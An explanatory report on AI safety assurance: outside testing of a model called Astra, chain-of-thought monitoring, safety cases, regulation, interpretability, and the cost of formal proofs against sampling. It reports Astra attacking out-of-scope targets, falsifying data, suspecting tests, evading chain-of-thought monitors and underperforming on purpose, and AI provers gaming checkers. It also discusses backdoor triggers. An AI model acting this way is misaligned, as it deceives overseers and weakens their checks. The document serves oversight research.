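Two outside organisations also tested Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute placed it in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. Apollo declined to treat this low rate as substantial evidence of alignment because the time was so short and the model's output so often expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

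### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

OpenAI also monitors Astra's chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes while it works towards an answer. In the ranking of checks from strict to weak, a chain of thought is closest to a plausible written account, except that the model writes it about its own work. It has been useful because models have often written down what they were doing, including when it was against the rules.

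OpenAI reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought has become less reliable. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what the text contains. When testers told Astra that a monitor was reading, it sometimes wrote much less and occasionally escaped detection. It could also underperform on purpose, when told to, without alerting monitors built to catch this. Astra can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning.

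In most of these tests, OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so the results show an ability more than a tendency. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that evasion may be limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's evidence does not justify such confidence. It also objects to counting some of the model's better behaviour as good news, because that behaviour could be a warning sign.

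The model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, along with its ability to work without writing anything down. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, such as by training the model against its monitors. So a check that takes little effort can become less useful just because models become more capable, even if nobody optimises against it.

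OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring all external use of Astra with tools as coming at "significant compute cost", and calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. OpenAI is now looking into alternatives, including monitors that read the model's internal activations. At least in this case, a developer was willing to use a lot of compute on a check that it knew to be imperfect.

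### Safety cases and policies

The approach the NSA adopted in 2011 has a close counterpart in AI, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A safety case can include a proof, but it can also rest on tests, monitoring and limits on how people use the system, and the reader has to judge whether together they show that the system is acceptably safe.

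*All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes Anthropic's policy as of 2025, which required the company to prepare an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The most difficult cases went to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The quoted requirement specifies what the argument must conclude but not what evidence about the model's internals it must contain.

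Anthropic came closest to a stricter standard in 2023, when it announced the first version of the policy. It said that a future safety level might require developers to use interpretability to show mechanistically that a model is unlikely to behave catastrophically. It described this as an unsolved research problem, and even a mechanistic demonstration need not be a proof.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it also dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Competition clearly weakened this commitment, but it was a commitment about safeguards, and Anthropic had never made an explanation of the model's workings a condition for continuing.

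OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers prepare safety cases before frontier training runs. A compact proof about the new model could come only at a later stage, because it takes the finished weights as input. Before the run, the safety case would have to rely on earlier models, the training method and security around the run.

### What the laws ask for

OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit two sets of legal requirements, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go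 beyond what the law requires.

Both laws let developers largely choose their own methods. The Californian law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that they write themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. Providers can use the code of practice to show that they comply.

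A duty to follow the state of the art could become stricter without a new law. If someone developed a usable proof method for large models, a regulator could argue that evaluations without it had fallen behind the state of the art. At present, the state of the art for large models consists of tests, so a developer can meet the duty by running good ones. Developers also do most of the work that sets this standard, so what they choose to research affects what regulators can later expect of them.

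### Practical and ambitious interpretability

Researchers disagree about which interpretability methods to pursue. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on the practical problem of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. When the requests differed from those in training, the autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal numbers. Linear probes also need little compute. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not call them useless.

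Late that year, the team described a broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They would instead start from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, use the simplest method that might work, and measure progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a problem that researchers can score now and resembles the one they care about, such as getting a model to reveal a secret they have trained it to keep. The team argued that researchers who pursue understanding for its own sake can easily mistake an attractive result for a real one, and that partial understanding is often useful. Current models also show more behaviour worth studying directly than models did when the field began.

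Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued for the more ambitious aim at about the same time. Two models can behave identically for different reasons, for example if one is honest and the other only pretends to be. Tests of behaviour can't easily separate them, but understanding the mechanism could. Gao compared this with fixing software, where a programmer who can follow the program step by step doesn't have to guess the fault from its symptoms. He also expected understanding to remain useful as models change, whereas a method tuned to today's models might not.

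Gao disputed the view that ambitious work has stalled. He and his colleagues had trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. They found small circuits for simple tasks in these models, and confirmed by ablation that the circuits were sufficient and necessary. The models are small, and they need far more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. Like Gross's proposals for suppressing noise, this approach changes the network to make it easier to understand.

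The two positions differ mostly on how far to trust proxies. DeepMind's team thinks that a researcher without a measurable task will lose direction. Gao's example of a model that pretends to be honest shows how a measurable task may mislead, because such a model would also do well on it. Researchers can partly address this with a proxy in which they plant the secret themselves, since they know the truth and can score the method against it, but a planted secret may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

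Neither side in this debate is asking for proofs. Gao's circuits pass an ablation test that is strict by the field's standards, and DeepMind's probes pass a test of accuracy on labelled examples. Even the most demanding programme would give a developer much weaker evidence than the accuracy bounds that researchers have proved for toy transformers.

### Cost, availability and purpose

The evidence that cost leads people to accept weaker checks is strongest in computer security. NIAP advertised cheaper evaluations, and the NSA named cost when it withdrew the separation kernel profile. Both also cited problems that more money wouldn't have solved, including laboratories that disagreed with one another and platforms too complex for the method. None of the AI documents discussed here records a developer or regulator declining a formal standard because of its cost. Anthropic's change of policy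 shows competition weakening a different commitment. OpenAI's spending on monitoring shows that developers sometimes adopt a check despite its high running cost.

For large AI models, the more direct explanation for accepting weaker evidence is that developers cannot get a useful guarantee today at any budget. Even for a small language model, bounds on the whole model are still too loose to guarantee anything, and nobody has formally defined the safe behaviour that a proof would have to establish.

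Availability depends partly on cost, however. Whether a method exists in five years depends on who funds the research now, and DeepMind's team moved away from full reverse engineering because it expected its limited effort to bring more benefit elsewhere. If cost is pushing standards down, it is most likely doing so through these choices about research, years before there is a formal standard to reject. The effect would also leave little trace in policies or system cards, because a company does not have to explain why it never required a method that doesn't exist.

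A weaker check can also be the right choice, as it was in Anthropic's search for suspicious transcripts. A linear probe that catches harmful requests doesn't have to explain the model. Formal verification suited a few narrow products evaluated under the Common Criteria, but would have been wasted effort on most others.

But a check that helps a developer find faults may not suit an overseer, who needs to know what the check missed before deciding whether to allow a release. Every fault found is useful to the developer, and Anthropic's feature search and OpenAI's simulated tasks work well for finding them. When a company presents their results as grounds for a release, it is using them to support the overseer's decision, and Apollo would not accept even 17 failures in 10,000 runs as strong evidence for that purpose.

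## What budget would make formal guarantees competitive

Software engineers have kept better records than AI researchers of what formal guarantees cost. The most detailed records are for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. It has a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification.

### The price of a verified kernel

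*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and its proof roughly 200,000 lines. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, within the range of 10 to 100 that Gross gave Filan for software verification in general.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse | 9 |
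| Specifications and proofs for this kernel | 11.5 |

The whole project cost about $3 million, or $362 per line of code. The team estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take less work and money because the tools now exist, requiring 8 person-years and costing $127 per line.

microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), by a member of the seL4 team, compares these costs with those of ordinary software. Leaving out the investment in tools, seL4 cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio, an unverified kernel that researchers had built in similar circumstances. Pistachio took about 6 person-years, so with the tools included seL4 took nearly four times as much work. The industry's rule of thumb for certification at EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, was about $1,000 per line, so by that measure the proof of seL4 cost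 less than EAL6 certification, which requires less evidence.

A proof also has to be updated when the code changes. Small optimisations that took the team a day to write took two or three days to verify, and one large optimisation took five person-months. But some later proofs took much less work than the first. Proving that no program can change data without permission took only 7.4 person-months, because the team could build on the existing proof. A developer who retrained a neural network would save work in this way only if the old explanation still fitted the new weights.

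The number of lines of proof per line of code is a poor guide to effort, because an automatic solver can shorten the written proof by filling in steps that a person would otherwise write out. microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) criticises papers that use this ratio to compare projects.

Even at $127 per line, verifying Linux's roughly 30 million lines of code with hand-written proofs would cost nearly $4 billion. Gross told Filan that 300 million or 3 billion lines of proof would matter much less if a developer could pay for computation instead of engineers with doctorates.

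### Proofs written by AI systems

People can use an AI system's proof without trusting the system, because a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. Researchers have measured how often AI systems write proofs that the checker accepts in three languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the logical work to an automatic solver. Verus is for programs in Rust, a language for low-level software, so its proofs must also handle details such as numbers too large for the machine. In Lean, the author usually has to supply the steps of the proof.

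*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) asked nine language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs meet them. Most of the tasks are small, with solutions of under 100 lines, and each model usually had five attempts. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 77 harder textbook algorithms, each with the same specification in three languages.

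| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model in each language | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini-3 Flash, up to 15 rounds of repair | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex, up to 8 rounds of repair | 43% | 12% | 12% |

Developers have since released stronger models, and success rates have been rising quickly. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs that lacked only their proofs, the best single model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

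Results from 2026 are better still, though on different tasks. In Kan and Kan's *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked inside a program that rejects incomplete proofs and proved all 318 statements in a library for the proof assistant Coq. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. People had already proved these statements, so the model may have seen the proofs in training. The model also proved 72 statements that nobody had yet carried over to the Lean version of another library.

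*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports that a process combining Claude Code with human review produced proofs for more than thirty algorithms, including a difficult graph algorithm. Zhang et al., who work on the kind of proof that seL4 needs, report a 53.88% success rate in one evaluation.

A model can also satisfy the proof checker without doing what the user wanted. Zhao and colleagues had a second AI model compare the accepted programs with the task descriptions, which lowered Gemini-3 Flash's success rate in Dafny from 56% to 40% and GPT-5.3 Codex's in Lean from 23% to 12%. Some programs assumed a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A checker can reject these automatically, but other programs implemented a simpler algorithm that passed because the specification allowed more than its author intended. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions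 by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak.

Checking these proofs can also be slow. Gross told Filan that the time a proof assistant needs can grow exponentially with the length of the program, and that one proof strategy in his doctoral work would have taken over 4,000 millennia to check. He attributes the slowness more to the proof assistants than to the problems. He estimates that at most two performance engineers have worked on Coq in its roughly 40 years. If he is right, ordinary engineering could eliminate much of the checking time.

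### Why cheaper proof-writing does not remove noise

AI systems that write proofs reduce the work of finding a guarantee. For a neural network, they could turn the paper argument *Q* into a machine-checked one and try many more ways of dividing the inputs into cases. They might also find more shortcuts like the "mean+diff" trick, which would improve some bounds.

However, an AI prover can't find a short proof if none exists. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short proof that structureless noise stays small. In those cases, an AI prover would have no advantage over a person.

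The success rates for software are therefore weak evidence about how soon proofs about networks will become tighter. A programmer usually has a reason for each line of code, and the proof spells those reasons out. Training doesn't record reasons for the weights it produces, and some weights may have none.

### The break-even point with random sampling

Suppose that a better explanation did make a useful bound possible. An overseer who wants to know how often a model fails on average, over inputs drawn from a known distribution, could still use random sampling instead. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

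(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*.

If checking a proof takes as much computation as *P* forward passes, the overseer could instead test the model on *P* samples, which can establish a failure rate below about 3/*P*. The proof is therefore the better choice only if the overseer needs to establish a lower failure rate.

Sampling can't give the certainty of a proof, but it can give more confidence with little extra computation. Reducing the chance of error from 5% to one in a million raises the limit from 3/*N* to 13.8/*N*, so keeping the same limit takes less than five times as many samples.

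For an overseer who cares only about the average failure rate, sampling gives a tighter figure than the best proofs for toy networks do with the same compute. The cubic proof for inputs of four numbers takes about 2²⁵ operations, enough to run the network at least 335 times. If none of those runs fails, which would happen about three times in four, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.9%. The proof guarantees only that the rate is below 4.7%, though it takes far less compute than brute force.

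The proposed crosscoder proof takes about one forward pass for each pair of features. With one million features, that is 10¹² passes, so the proof is worth running only if the overseer needs a failure rate below about 3 in 10¹². OpenAI's largest alignment test of GPT-6 Astra covered 54,218 tasks. A developer with the budget to measure average behaviour could run far more tests than that before a proof became the better option.

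Long test cases make a proof more competitive, because the same number of passes covers fewer of them. If each pass in the proof handles one token but each test case is a conversation of 10,000 tokens, 10¹² passes are enough to test only 100 million conversations. The break-even failure rate is then about 3 in 100 million conversations.

### The same cost as a share of training

Comparing 10¹² passes with the computation used in training shows whether a developer could run that many. Assume that the model trained on 15 trillion tokens and that training takes about three times as much computation per token as a forward pass, because training also works backwards through the network to adjust the weights. Training then takes about as much computation as 45 trillion one-token forward passes.

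| Features | Passes to check | Break-even failure rate | Cost if a pass covers 1 token | Cost if a pass covers 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10¹⁰ | 3 in 10¹⁰ | 0.02% of training | 22% of training |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 3 in 10¹² | 2% of training | 22 times training |
| 10 million | 10¹⁴ | 3 in 10¹⁴ | 2.2 times training | 2,200 times training |

The break-even column assumes that a test case takes as much compute as one pass in the proof. The table leaves out the extra compute that attention needs on long inputs, the work of finding the proof, and the smaller part of the crosscoder proof that goes through the data.

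With one million features, the cost could be 2% of the cost of training or 22 times the cost of training, depending on how much text each pass has to cover. A developer willing to double the cost of training, as the Alignment Research Center is, would accept the first but not the second.

The table shows only how much computation checking would take, and the bound could still be vacuous. Gross expected a useful bound to need about as many features as data points. In that case, the pairwise proof would take about five trillion times as much computation as training.

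### Failures that sampling misses

The break-even calculation assumes that inputs are drawn at random from a known distribution, so it doesn't apply when an attacker chooses them. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A random five-token sequence has about a 1 in 3 × 10²³ chance of matching, so no feasible amount of random sampling would find the trigger, but someone who knew it could use it every time.

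A proof about the average would miss the trigger too, because the failure rate could be below 3 in 10¹² even with the trigger present. Ruling out the trigger requires a proof that no input in the set causes the failure. Sampling can't establish this unless it covers the whole set, so there is no low-compute alternative to proof here. However, most complexity theorists think that claims that no bad input exists lack short proofs in general.

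The other problem for sampling is that conditions in use may differ from those in the test. Users may ask for things that the test didn't include, or the model may behave differently when it detects a test. A proof about the test distribution has the same weakness, but a very low bound leaves room for the failure rate to rise. If no input becomes more than *k* times as likely as it was in the test, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of *k*. With a bound of 3 in 10¹², a millionfold change leaves the failure rate below 3 in a million. OpenAI's test supports a limit of 1 in 18,000 for the most severe actions, so a hundredfold change would allow a failure rate of 1 in 180.

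This margin doesn't cover inputs that had no chance of appearing in the test. When Filan asked about rare failures, Gross suggested proving the theorem over a much broader distribution, such as all token sequences up to a certain length with equal weight. But almost all such sequences are gibberish, so a model could fail on every meaningful sentence and still have a tiny average failure rate. The theorem would have to give real text much more weight or hold for every sequence.

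### When a developer gains from a stricter check

Let *L* be the loss that a failure would cause, *s* the share of that loss that the developer would bear, Δ*p* the amount by which the stricter check lowers the probability of the failure, and *C* its extra cost. A developer that considers only its own expected costs gains from the stricter check if

*s* × *L* × Δ*p* > *C*.

Suppose that a failure would cause $10 billion in losses, the developer would bear 10% of them, and the stricter check would lower the probability of failure by one percentage point. The check is then worth up to $10 million to the developer and $100 million to everyone affected. A check that costs $50 million would benefit society, but the developer would lose money by paying for it.

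With one million features and a $1 billion training run, checking the proof costs about $22 million when each pass covers one token. The developer in the example would decline to pay this, but would accept if it bore more than about 22% of the loss. When each pass covers 1,000 tokens, checking costs $22 billion, which is more than the entire loss, so no liability rule could make it worthwhile.

Liability raises *s*, but only up to what the developer can pay. A company with $20 billion in assets can pay at most 2% of a $1 trillion loss. Requiring insurance could help if the insurer covered more than the company could and charged less for models that passed the stricter check.

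Delay is another part of *C*. If a developer expects to lose $100 million in revenue for each month it postpones a release, a one-month delay for proof work costs far more than the $22 million of computation. Faster AI provers would reduce this cost even if they didn't improve the bound.

An audit rule works differently because a developer can't release the model without passing. If the rule accepts several checks, a developer that cares only about release will choose the cheapest one it can pass. Current laws largely allow this because they leave the method to the developer. Suppose a check that can be gamed costs $1 million, the proof costs $22 million, and an auditor has a 10% chance of catching a developer that games the cheaper check. For the proof to be the better choice, the expected penalty must exceed the $21 million difference in cost, so the fine must exceed $210 million.

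A rule that required a proof would remove that choice, but the developer would still have an incentive to spend as little as possible on passing. It could prove an easy theorem, such as one about a small region or a harmless property. The certificate would be valid, but Δ*p* would be close to zero, or negative if the certificate led people to give up other precautions.

A vacuous bound gives nobody a reason to change a decision, so its Δ*p* is zero. The condition then fails for any positive cost, however large the possible loss. Even a non-vacuous bound has value only if someone would act on it, for example by delaying the release until the model passed.

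### Simplifying a model before proving anything

A developer can go further than fine-tuning a network to suppress noise. Gross suggested simplifying the network, working out how it operates, and then having an AI system write a new version that follows the same principles but is easier to prove things about.

The history of seL4 offers some support for designing with a proof in mind. The team first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language that suits formal reasoning, and then translated it into C. The kernel took 2.2 person-years to write, compared with about 6 for Pistachio, so writing the prototype first doesn't seem to have added to the development effort. The verified version was a little slower, needing 227 processor cycles to pass a short message between programs, compared with 188 for the fastest unverified version.

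But the seL4 team knew what every part of its kernel was for, whereas researchers would have to discover this for a language model before they could rewrite it. The rewritten model might also lack abilities that nobody understood well enough to preserve. A developer would have to include the lost performance in *C*, and for a general-purpose model it could be much larger than the cost of checking.

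### Proving the outputs instead of the model

Gross thinks it makes "a lot more sense" to prove things about an AI system's outputs than about the system itself. For a critical system that needs to behave predictably, he would rather have a language model write a small program than put the language model inside the system. The program takes less computation to run, and a proof about it holds whatever the language model's objective was. Gross has a stake in this approach, since he told Filan that he and Rajashree Agrawal were founding a start-up to scale up AI-assisted verification.

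Some theorems about software are easy to state. When a programmer reorganises code without meaning to change what it does, the theorem is that the old and new versions behave identically. Gross considered this a good early demonstration. For other tasks, somebody has to write a specification, and *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how hard that is.

Ma and colleagues produced a formal specification, a corrected program and a proof for each of 500 reports of real faults in Python software. In one case, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the calculated box to contain every point and each of its sides to touch one. It must reject the original faulty code and most versions of the corrected code with one small change.

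They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on these tasks:

- About a quarter of its solutions that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input.
- When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct formal specification, the share of tasks solved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%.
- When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one.

Ma and colleagues report that only 56% of the model's specifications passed their audit. They also report that 51% of the specifications failed on solved tasks and 92% on unsolved ones, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure because it implies that more than half failed overall. By either count, the specifications are a serious weak point. Most of the bad ones covered only part of the required behaviour.

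Even with a good specification, proof covers only part of the problem. Ma and colleagues verify the new code but not the existing functions it calls. They describe each of those functions with an axiom, a statement the proof assumes is true, and test the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs. They also compare the verified program with the repository's Python code on at least 100,000 generated inputs. The guarantee for the software as a whole therefore depends partly on sampling, though any remaining errors are confined to a few places that a reviewer can identify.

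The cost of proving outputs also depends on how many proofs are needed. A program needs only one proof, however many times it runs, but an AI system that acts directly needs a new proof for every action. At $1 per proof, proofs for a system that takes a million actions a day would cost $365 million a year.

Many useful outputs have no formal specification. Filan pointed out that people still fly aircraft and direct air traffic, presumably because nobody has written a program that does these jobs as well as they do. Critical systems might likewise need a flexible AI system that nobody can prove much about. Gross replied that he might be underestimating how powerful future provers will be. He conceded that such provers would have to explain why the systems behave well, so the problem of explaining a network would remain.

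### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes proving claims about an AI system's effects on the world. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Filan found the proposal ambiguous about whether the proofs concern the AI system or its outputs. Proofs about the system need tight bounds on a large network, while a verifier for outputs can check each proposed program or action without analyzing the network.

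Andrew Dickson objected later in 2024 that proofs guarantee things about symbols, not about the physical world. The threats people most want to rule out, such as an engineered disease, involve biology and human behaviour, which he considers too complex to model well enough for a proof. Even a good model would need very precise data about starting conditions. Dickson also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

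Supporters reply that they never meant the guarantee to hold without a world model, and that stating the model openly allows others to criticise it. They also argue that a cautious model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail. A proof based on it still holds if the model allows for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for some things that couldn't. The drawback is that the verifier will reject some safe actions, much as worst-case assumptions about noise lower the bound for a good network.

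The axioms used by Ma and colleagues show how this reply works for software. A proof stays valid even if an axiom guarantees less than the function does. A computer can test an axiom by running the function 100,000 times, but nobody can run an epidemic that many times to test a model of one. Dickson's objection is therefore weaker for software and for machines that engineers can test thoroughly, and stronger for biology and society. Some of the largest possible losses are in biology and society, where a developer would find it hardest to estimate how much a proof lowered the risk.
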